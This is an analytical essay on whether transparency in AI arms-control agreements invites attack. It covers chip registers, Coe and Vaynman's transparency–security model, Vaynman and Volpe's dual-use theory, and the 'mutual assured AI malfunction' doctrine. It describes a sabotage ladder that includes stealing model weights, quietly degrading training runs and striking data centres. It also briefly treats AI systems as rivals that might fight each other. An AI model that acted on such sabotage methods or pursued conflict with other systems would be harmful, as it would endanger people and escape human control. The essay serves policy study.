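# Transparency between AI rivals and the risk of a first strike

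## What AI rivals could disclose and what an attacker could do with it

In arms control, transparency means letting a rival learn facts about one's capabilities, intentions or sites, by choice or under an agreement. Governments have used it since at least 1922, when the leading naval powers gave each other inventories of their largest warships. Transparency can help rivals avoid an arms race or a war, but it can also help one of them plan an attack. Researchers who design agreements on advanced AI have encountered the same problem.

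*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Even if both governments preferred this agreement to a race or a war, neither would trust the other to stop, so each would have to prove that it had. Under Article V of the draft, each party has 120 days to gather its AI chips into declared facilities and to file a register of every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and each party updates it at least every 90 days. A government could use its rival's register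 to check for cheating, but also to choose targets for an attack.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidated assets are "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", but they count this as an advantage, since a government that expects to lose its chips if it cheats has less reason to cheat. They cite as a precedent START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, which included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. But a government that files the register has no guarantee that its rival will strike only in response to cheating. The rival could use the register just as easily to strike whenever it saw an advantage in doing so.

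### The rivals

A rival here can be a state, a laboratory, or an AI system whose goals conflict with another system's. Almost all the evidence concerns states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. By the paper's count, the arms races in those settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

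Laboratories, by contrast, mostly have to fear that competitors will steal their models or sabotage their systems, at least until a government gets involved. For AI systems there is theory. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* asks why artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) might fight when another outcome would be better for all of them, and its argument is based on game theory rather than observed behaviour. Much of the reasoning about AI systems therefore borrows from the history of states. This is not always safe, because an AI system might be able to do things that no government can, such as letting a rival inspect a copy of it.

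### Four kinds of disclosure

A rival could disclose its intentions, its aggregate capability, its current activity or the location of its assets, and a nervous neighbour and an attacker would value these very differently. Coe and Vaynman's formal model leaves out these differences and treats openness as one quantity, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

Intentions include what a rival wants, what settlement it would accept, and how bad it thinks a fight would be. A government that was certain that its rival did not want to attack could relax a good deal, but intentions are hard to prove and can change. Clifton gives the case of a country that will soon become much stronger. It may mean no harm today, but its neighbour may still attack now because nothing guarantees that the country will stay peaceful once it is stronger. Coe and Vaynman argue that with good enough monitoring it would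 not matter whether either side had aggressive aims, since each would catch the other's cheating and respond in time. Knowing a rival's intentions does not help an attacker find targets, but it does help the attacker judge whether the rival will back down. A government that admits it would accept almost any terms to avoid a war can expect to be offered harsh ones.

Aggregate capability is a total, such as the number of chips a country owns or the computation available to it, and doesn't include where the parts are. The case for disclosing this is strongest. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and a fight would lose each of them 10. Side B has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and will not settle for less. Side A believes B's chance is only 30%, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 and will not settle for less than that. Their demands total 110, but there is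 only 100 to divide, so they fight. If B can prove its real strength, A's expectation falls to 40 − 10 = 30, and any division that gives B between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. Clifton, following the political scientist James Fearon, treats such private information as one of the main reasons why rational parties fight.

An attacker can learn from a total how large an attack it would need and how likely it is to win, which matters most to a side whose own total is disappointing. The attacker can't learn from it where to aim. Repeated reports may reveal more than the totals themselves. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, Daley (2026) warns that a series of aggregate reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

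Current activity is what the chips are doing now, especially whether someone is using them to train a much more powerful model. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. This warning gives each side less reason to prepare for the worst. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a government without a clear view of its rival's work may miss signs of an advance that gives the rival dominance, or may mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Daley concedes that a leading country that expects its short lead to become permanent has little reason to join such an agreement, because advance notice would weaken the advantage it seeks.

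An attacker could learn a lot from the same declarations. To confirm that a training run stayed under the limit, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley notes that the answers could also show how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national-security work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the mere pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance. If they are right, a state that announces a very large training run could reassure a rival that nothing is going on in secret, but also reveal how long the rival has left to act.

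Disclosing only the location of data centres reassures a rival least. A government with no plan to attack has little use for the coordinates, except that its inspectors need them to visit the sites and count what is there. A register also makes cheating easier to prove, because once each side has declared all its sites, an undeclared one is a violation regardless of what happened inside. An attacker would find locations more useful than any other disclosure, unless it already knew them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, in which case a register would mainly add the smaller ones.

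These four kinds of disclosure are harder to separate in practice than on paper. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a limit on an activity, a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so proof would sometimes require a visit to the site, which would also give the visitors a chance to spy. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number (there were other disagreements too), and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

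### First and second strikes

Revealing a location can be much more dangerous than revealing a total, for reasons nuclear strategists worked out long ago. In their terms, a counterforce strike targets a rival's means of fighting or retaliating rather than its cities. In a first strike, one side attacks before its rival does, hoping to leave the rival unable to retaliate. A side that could absorb such an attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability, and as long as both sides have one, neither gains by striking first.

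Whether a side has that capability depends heavily on where it keeps its missiles. A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground. Because it is large and never moves, an attacker can locate it from a satellite photograph taken years ago and aim one or two accurate warheads at it. If a side keeps 100 missiles in 100 known silos and each silo has a 90% chance of being destroyed, ten missiles will survive on average.

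This kind of planning fails against a submarine at sea. The ocean hides the boat, knowing where it was yesterday is little help in finding it today, and an attacker that misses even one boat may face all the weapons it carries. The submarine's protection is location uncertainty, the attacker's ignorance of which of many possible places holds the real target. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore list a "transparent ocean", in which AI could find submarines, among the breakthroughs that might erode nuclear deterrence. A government can tell its rival how many submarines it has with fairly little loss of protection, but revealing where they are would defeat the purpose of having them.

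Vulnerable forces are dangerous even when nobody wants a war. If the owner of those 100 silos waits and is attacked, it will have about ten missiles left, whereas if it launches first it can use all 100. This hardly matters in a calm year, but in a crisis a government that would never have chosen war may decide that waiting is too risky. Its rival can make the same calculation, so it too has a reason to hurry. Some states try to escape this pressure by preparing to launch as soon as their sensors report incoming missiles, but that exposes them to false alarms. For example, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, the early-warning system China is developing might lead it to mistake an American missile test for an attack.

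### Weights, compute and backups

An AI rival's closest equivalents to missiles are its weights, compute and backups. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Compute means the chips, power and networks that developers use to train and run models. Most of it is in data centres, which Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres. Backups are spare copies of the weights, which let an owner restart a model after losing the original if enough compute survives to run it.

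A large data centre is a fixed target, rather like a missile silo. A backup of an AI system in an unknown place is harder to attack, a little like a submarine, but it can't be used to retaliate unless it has chips to run on.

A more important difference from missiles is that a nuclear-armed state that lost all its data centres would still have its nuclear weapons. It could still retaliate, so an attack on its AI would not be a first strike in the full sense. It would be closer to a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Analysts do discuss such attacks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, discusses sabotage and cyberattack before missiles and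 bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The comparison with missile silos applies more directly to a rival whose AI is itself the means of retaliation, such as a state that relies on AI to run its defences, or an AI system that has nothing except its weights and the chips they run on.

### Three views and the questions that divide them

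Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that where it is severe, no agreement can satisfy both sides. They do not think it is always severe, and they found Cold War agreements with inspections in the rare cases where both governments judged it mild.

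Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are already relatively easy to sabotage, with or without a treaty, and that this vulnerability can keep the peace. Each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they recommend more transparency into data centres as one of the measures to maintain it.

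On a third view, a rival can show its strength or intentions and still hide its weaknesses. Clifton imagines a party with two secrets, its military strength and a technology it does not want others to learn about. It could prove its strength and keep quiet about the technology. Or it could reveal both on condition that the other side first commits not to use the knowledge to do harm, which is called conditional disclosure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports this view somewhat, finding that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Daley, however, thinks it is still conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing can work this way against a hostile state, separating proof of compliance from all other information.

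Much of this disagreement is about facts. If inspectors in past agreements seldom gave attackers anything useful, the fear that openness invites attack has much less support. If the weights would survive a strike in backups and the owner could replace its chips quickly, a target list would be of little use to an attacker, but the threat of sabotage would also do little to deter a bid for dominance. Showing strength while hiding weakness depends on whether a rival can verify a total without learning the locations behind it, and whether it can verify how a data centre uses its compute without exposing the site. If neither is possible, a government that wants to prove it has kept its word would still have to file the register.

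## The view that openness invites attack

A state that has kept its side of an agreement may still refuse to let inspectors in. Its rival will probably take the refusal as a sign of cheating, although the state may only fear what the rival would do with the inspectors' findings. Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to work out when this fear prevents an agreement that would benefit both sides.

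### How the model works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. B may try to arm. A can respond with a "costly action", which might be an invasion, limited strikes, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these as equivalent, and "conflict" here means any of them. An attack on a rival's data centres would count, but so would much milder responses.

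In each period, A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of what they dispute. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. A cannot see this decision, but it may detect the investment by the start of the next period. A always has its own spies and satellites, and an open B also gives it help such as access for inspectors, permission for surveillance flights or written reports.

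The table defines the symbols and gives invented numbers for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value now of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| k | B's cost of investing in arms for one period | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ(closed), τ(open) | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, when B is closed or open | 0.2 when closed |
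| W(A, closed), W(B, closed) | Each side's value from conflict if B is closed and has not armed | 5 and 3.5 |
| W(A, open), W(B, open) | The same if B is open | varies |
| W(A, newly armed), W(B, newly armed) | The same once B has armed | 2 and 7 |
| V(A, closed), V(B, closed) | What each side can expect if there is no deal | 5 and 3.5 |
| S | Surplus: what the two sides gain in total from keeping a deal instead of letting it collapse | 1.5 when closed |

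The disputed thing yields 1 each period. A payoff loses a tenth of its value with each period of waiting (δ = 0.9), so the thing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10 in total. If the two sides fight while B is closed, A gets 5, B gets 3.5 and the conflict destroys the remaining 1.5.

Without a deal, B will invest in arms, because A would have to offer a newly armed B at least 7 to keep the peace. A expects this, and with these numbers it does better to fight at once. B stays closed throughout, even though it can't hide its plans to arm from A. In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed only because openness would help A in a conflict. So in their model, a state's secrecy is not evidence that it is hiding something about its arming.

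### A deal without inspectors

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it better terms in return, but B admits no inspectors. The deal can last only if B expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(closed)(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W(B, newly armed) − V(B, closed)]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. Arming would raise B's value from 3.5 to 7, a gain of 3.5, but the attempt has only a 30% chance of working. The gain is also discounted by a factor of 0.9 because it comes a period later, and trying lowers B's value by 0.1. The temptation is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 × 3.5 − 0.1 = 0.845.

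The left side is what B risks. A can use at most the surplus of 1.5 to reward B for complying. B loses this reward if its arming succeeds, because A would then notice, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. When A's spies and satellites have a 20% chance of detecting a failed attempt, B's expected loss is only 0.594, so it cheats. The chance of detection would have to be about 47% to deter B.

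Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises if B could arm more quickly or gain more by arming. They argue, for example, that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating would shift the balance of power less. By the same reasoning, a complete halt to advanced AI would need closer monitoring than a rule that left both sides with similar systems.

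### A deal with inspectors

If A cannot reach 47% on its own, B can open up and help it. The same condition then applies with τ(open) in place of τ(closed), but A's inspectors may also learn things that would help it in a conflict. A may then prefer to attack a rival that has kept its word. B, for its part, can shut the inspectors out and start arming. An open deal must be worth at least as much to each side as these alternatives, which gives what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement:

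1 + δW(A, open) − k + δ[λW(B, newly armed) + (1 − λ)V(B, closed)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the value of the current period, since B can cheat only after it has accepted A's offer. The next term is what A would get by attacking an open B one period later. The rest is what B would get by closing its doors and arming. With the example's numbers, the condition becomes

1 + 0.9 × W(A, open) − 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3.5] ≤ 10

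and it holds only if W(A, open) is no more than about 5.56. There is a simpler way to see this. Valued from the next period, closing and arming would be worth about 4.44 to B, so a deal must give B at least that much. This leaves at most 5.56 out of 10 for A, and if A could get more by attacking, no division would satisfy both sides.

A expects 5 from a conflict with a closed B, so openness can add only 0.56 before A has a reason to attack. Whether a deal can work depends on how much A learns from inspections. Suppose that every extra ten percentage points of detection adds 0.05 to A's value from conflict and takes the same amount from B. Inspections that raised detection from 20% to 60% would then lift A's value to 5.2, and a deal would work. The minimum chance of detection needed to deter B would rise slightly, to about 52%, because A would need better terms and have less left to reward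 B. If every ten points added 0.3 instead, A's value would reach 5.56 at only about 39% detection, and any inspections good enough to deter B would also give A a reason to attack.

### The promise that A cannot make

Coe and Vaynman's most surprising finding is that a deal is always possible if inspections give A no advantage in a conflict, however strongly B is tempted to cheat. This holds even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of the cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. A would therefore be no worse off for having signed, and both sides would benefit from not having to arm or fight while the deal lasted.

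If this is right, rivals fail to agree because A cannot make a binding promise never to use what its inspectors learn. Fear of cheating cannot be the reason, since inspections could always remove it. Suppose that inspections would raise the value of conflict for A to 6. A then needs at least 6 from the deal and B needs 4.44, a total of 10.44, but there is only 10 to divide. If A could make the binding promise, it would settle for anything above 5. The two demands would then total 9.44, and both sides could gain. A would be glad to make such a promise, but nobody can enforce it and B knows that A would profit by breaking it.

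Coe and Vaynman's proof, however, relies on periods so short that B is unlikely to finish arming within any one of them. In the worked example, once the chance of finishing passes about 46%, even certain detection cannot save the deal, because B would too often be armed before A could react. This could be important for AI. If a laboratory could get from a permitted model to a decisive one between two inspection reports, monitoring would fail even if it revealed nothing that would help an attacker.

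### What makes the trade-off severe

In the worked example, the outcome depended on how fast A's value from conflict rose as detection improved. Coe and Vaynman attribute that rate to how closely A has to inspect B and what else A sees while inspecting. A has to look more closely for things that are small, resemble civilian goods, or can be built quickly or at many sites. What else A sees depends on which other secrets B keeps in the same place.

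They compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The reactors and enrichment plants that produce the material are large, few and slow, so inspectors could visit them without seeing much else. Building the weapon is a small job that a state could do quickly at any of its military bases and pass off as testing of conventional explosives. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to many bases, where they would also see much that had nothing to do with the ban.

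*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) turns these observations into two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses follow different paths of development, how states deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it between them. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look harder when distinguishability is low, and this closer inspection shows them more when integration is high.

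Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But these uses are few and mostly isolated from other activities, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the host's army, and states have accepted inspections. Navies and merchants, by contrast, use ships everywhere, but battleships are so easy to recognise that governments could limit them without inspections.

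When a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail. They examined 24 weapons technologies and placed five of them there for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. States agreed limits on only one of the five, biotechnology, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems.

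Vaynman and Volpe also explain how inspecting a civilian site could help an attacker. If a treaty limited armed drones, inspectors might visit commercial drone factories to check that none were secretly building armed ones. The inspectors would learn how many drones the country could produce in a war, and their government could add the factories to its list of targets or look for ways to sabotage them.

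This evidence is useful, but it covers only five technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the theory, also chose the categories. They left out the means of production and components such as microprocessors because neither is a weapon in itself, so their data don't cover AI chips. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in the dead zone, but this extends the theory to a new case without testing it.

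### Better sensors, better spies

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that how A uses new technology determines whether inspectors can learn more about compliance and less about everything else. Sensors that work from outside B's territory, such as small satellites, make agreements easier. A would use them to spy on B anyway, so using them to check a treaty does B no extra harm.

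If a sensor does need B's permission, B will want what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which means that the two sides can limit what the device collects and B can confirm the limit. A fixed camera meets this standard fairly well because its direction and resolution are easy to set and check. A human inspector meets it less well, because B can choose where she goes and confiscate her notes but cannot control where she looks or find out what she remembers.

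AI is worse still, in Vaynman's view. Before A had AI, B could reasonably guess which facts it needed to hide. Once A can use AI to combine an inspector's report with satellite images, intercepted messages and much else, B can no longer tell which harmless-looking detail will let A work out the rest. A could try to reassure B by showing how its software works, but this would reveal A's own secrets, and A may not fully understand the software. Vaynman was writing in 2021, and some of her examples of AI's mistakes are dated, but her worry about what A could infer has, if anything, become more justified as the systems have improved. Daley adds that B must also consider what A could later extract from stored records with better systems.

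Technology can also make B better at concealing secrets that the treaty doesn't cover, which lets it admit inspectors more safely. But the same technology usually helps B conceal violations too, and A will then demand closer inspections. Vaynman expects AI to help more with hiding violations, and concludes that it will make agreements with intrusive monitoring less likely overall.

A register of sites would be unsafe even with perfect control over sensors because, as Vaynman notes, it would contain the locations an attacker needs.

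### A data centre with several kinds of user

A data centre might run a company's chatbot, host academic research and analyse intelligence for a defence ministry. If an agreement forbade training runs above a certain size, rival A would want to know whether rival B was complying.

Outsiders can easily find a data center but can't tell what its chips are computing, which makes its use hard to distinguish in Vaynman and Volpe's terms. Conversion is also very fast, because an operator could switch the chips from answering customers' questions to a banned training run by loading different software.

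A would therefore have to look inside, where all the users share the same machines. Records detailed enough to reveal a forbidden training run might also expose the company's trade secrets and the researchers' methods. A might infer from a sudden rise in the ministry's workload that B was preparing for a crisis. Inspectors who traced the power and network connections would also learn which ones an attacker would need to cut.

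The severity of the trade-off depends on the rule. If the agreement limited only the number of large data centres, A could rely mostly on satellites, and a visit would add little to A's value from conflict. A limit on what the chips may do is much harder to check safely. Even so, *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches a more hopeful conclusion than the dead zone would suggest: verifying rules on AI in data centres could become possible within a few years, given serious effort and new hardware built for that narrow purpose.

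B could also move the ministry's work to a separate building and open only the original one. This would protect its military secrets, but A would wonder what the ministry's chips were doing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran left a similar gap because it provided close monitoring at civilian plants and none at the military bases where weapons work might take place. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that perfect monitoring would have been too dangerous for Iran to accept and that imperfect monitoring may be enough.

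Another option is to ban an activity for everyone, so that nobody has to tell military from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made cheating much easier to spot but deprived their economies of cars and lorries. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would similarly halt all work towards superintelligence, whoever does it, and so would give up whatever benefits the forbidden models might have brought.

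In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware for military systems, and companies would join partly to keep access to valuable markets. This could reduce the need for intrusive inspections if most members complied. But a government that wanted to cheat could run its military work on unmarked civilian hardware, and inspectors would again have to look inside the data centre to catch it.

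### How far the assumptions hold

Some of Coe and Vaynman's many simplifications matter more for AI than others. In their basic model, B is either open or closed. They say that letting the two sides bargain over the degree of openness would not change the main result, because sometimes no degree would work. This is true if more detection always brings more exposure at a fixed rate. But negotiators can change the rate by choosing a different kind of inspection, which may make a severe trade-off mild. American and Soviet negotiators changed the rate this way before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

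The basic model also allows only B to arm, whereas the United States and China are both developing AI and each would want to monitor the other. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and reach much the same conclusion. A deal is possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both sides, but a severe trade-off on either side can prevent it.

A more serious problem is that both sides know every number in the table, and A is unsure only about whether B has secretly invested. A therefore understands why B refuses inspections, whereas American officials in the 1990s mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof that it was hiding weapons. For AI, the numbers would be even harder to agree on, because nobody knows how much a lead would be worth or how quickly a rival could gain one.

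This assumption also leaves out one of the main benefits of openness. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's AI capabilities and may miscalculate. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that a government might attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a disarming weapon. Coe and Vaynman's model excludes such mistakes, so it probably understates what B could gain by opening up.

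Their model has no false alarms either, so A may miss an investment but never detects one that didn't happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, although a high one would make deals harder to sustain because B might be punished even if it was honest. Even a 2% chance of a false accusation in each monthly report would give an honest B a better than one in five chance of being accused within a year. The rate could well be higher in a data centre where permitted and forbidden work look alike.

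Coe and Vaynman also assume that openness can never help B in a conflict or hurt A, because B would already have revealed any information that worked in its favour. But B may be unable to prove its strength without giving A the access that a deal would provide. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that B may also keep a strength secret because A would find a countermeasure. In both cases, B could have strengths that A does not know about. If B could reveal them on condition that A did not misuse the information, a deal might be easier to reach than the model implies.

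Finally, in the model, A's advantage disappears as soon as B shuts the inspectors out. This is plausible for knowledge that soon goes out of date, such as which chips are busy this week. But A will still know where a data centre is, and B cannot easily move the building. Because B cannot undo revealing a location, it has more reason for caution than it has in the model.

### Three ways out

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that should ease the trade-off, but leave testing them to later research. The most direct is a third party that inspects B and tells A only whether B has complied. If both sides trusted it completely, A would get its assurance and learn nothing else. But A may suspect that the monitor would cover up a violation, and B may suspect that A has placed spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. An AI monitor would be an especially attractive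 target for spies because its records could hold the secrets of several leading laboratories.

Open societies should also find agreements easier. If a free press already reports on a country's economy and armed forces, and civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites, inspections expose fewer secrets. Openness helps most when both rivals are open, and a government is unlikely to free its press to sign a treaty. It also helps less if the firms that own the data centres do secret work for the state. During the Cold War the United States, the more open side, tended to favour inspections, while the Soviet Union tended to resist them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could face the same difficulty.

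The remaining remedy is for A to see more without B's help. Coe and Vaynman suspect that spy satellites are one reason most arms control agreements date from the later twentieth century. Satellites can find large data centres and perhaps count them, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. They also do not make B safer, since A can use the same pictures to plan an attack whether or not there is a treaty.

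## The view that exposure is unavoidable and can deter

If a rival's satellites have already found a data centre, its owner gives away little by declaring where it is. Supporters of openness argue that nobody can hide a large data centre. They also argue that a rival who does not know what work is done inside may assume the worst and attack, and that two rivals who can each wreck the other's AI projects will both hold back.

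### Visible buildings, hidden work

Hendrycks and colleagues think that satellite images would easily reveal an undeclared data centre. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the government gathered its chips in a desert compound for this project, China could watch the site from orbit and attack it before the project succeeded.

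On this view, burying the compound would not help much. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. The machines would be hard to cool, and the site would be extremely hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and insiders could still get in, and a rival would have several extra years to sabotage construction.

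In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps writes that a government can count missiles, but outsiders find it hard to assess progress in AI because it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. If satellites reveal the building but not the work inside, secrecy leaves the owner vulnerable, because the attacker already knows where to aim and the owner has withheld the information most likely to persuade it not to attack.

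Kreps bases her argument on the security dilemma, an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state acts to protect itself, others may feel less safe, and if they can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones, they assume the worst. They may then strike before they fall behind. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These crises had other causes too, and the two sides would have quarrelled over Berlin however much they knew about each other's weapons. Kreps expects the same danger in the years before AGI arrives, and would prefer those years to be short. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, because he thinks speed itself causes accidents by pushing competitors to neglect safety.

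Hendrycks and colleagues add two cases in which people considered attacking a rising power. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both cases show how frightening a rival's growing strength can be. They are weaker evidence that secrecy provokes attack, because openness would not have slowed either rival's growth.

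The openness Kreps wants is also fairly limited. She does not ask anyone to publish code or admit inspectors. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results, the scale of their training runs and roughly how much compute they use. They can share this information without revealing locations, so her argument supports disclosing capability and activity much more than locations. She also admits that a state which opens up while its rival stays closed may be worse off, and that a government betting on a temporary lead has reason to stay closed. She therefore proposes small steps that each side can verify.

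### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that exposure can itself keep the peace. A state that makes a serious attempt to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and a state that foresees this has less reason to begin. They modelled this standoff, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, and they expect the two to coexist.

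The threat behind MAIM is a ladder of increasingly violent actions:

| Step | Examples given by Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages; spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; quietly degrading a training run; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
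| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats against targets unrelated to AI |

They expect the lower steps to be enough in most cases. They write that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Covert sabotage would also be hard to recognise, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons and a developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, as a precedent. They urge governments to improve such methods so that governments never need to use missiles.

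If this view is right, a register of sites adds less danger than it first appears to. A saboteur who wants to corrupt a training run needs an insider or a software flaw, and the building's location is of little use except for bombing it. What inspectors see inside the building could help a saboteur more than its location would.

### What each side must be able to see

For MAIM to work, a government has to know that its rivals are willing and able to sabotage its AI project, and the rivals have to know that it knows. Otherwise the government may go ahead with the project, or mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance.

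A government also has to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work, or it may sabotage data centres that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty as an example of transparency. Under the treaty, states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand similar access to data centres, including inspections. A state that refused would leave its rivals to decide from espionage alone whether to attack.

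Finally, both sides have to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, because a side with good defences might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar agreements not to fortify data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear that a bid for dominance was coming.

They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But this might also make an attack more likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, because an attack there seems more likely to escalate. A remote site makes those threats less believable, because the attacker can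 expect few deaths and perhaps a milder response.

Mueller sees a broader conflict between protecting a project and reassuring a rival, because a state cannot maximize both. He advises reducing the weaknesses that might invite an attack. He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure China, because American AI is spread across many private companies with much duplication.

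### Who would hold back

In a nuclear standoff, governments refrain from attacking because the victim could retaliate, whereas under MAIM they refrain from building more powerful AI because rivals could attack. MAIM may therefore explain why the leader in AI would hold back, but it does not explain what would stop rivals from attacking a state that had already held back. To be deterred, a potential attacker has to fear retaliation, so exposure protects a state only if its means of retaliation would survive a first strike.

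A nuclear-armed state could still retaliate after losing its data centres, because its missiles do not depend on them. Fearon argues in the same collection that even AGI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another if the other deployed its forces properly. This should discourage a large open attack on American or Chinese data centres. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, and Mueller gives several reasons.

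The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind. Suppose the leader's AI project is worth 100 to it and the laggard's is worth 40. If the laggard destroys the leader's project and loses its own in return, it loses 40 while the leader loses 100. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The leader could threaten something worse, but few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run. The leader also may not know whom to punish, since a saboteur can hide its identity more easily than a state that launches missiles, though Mueller adds that attacks small enough to deny probably achieve less. A government that is desperate enough may attack even if it expects severe retaliation, as Japan did in 1941.

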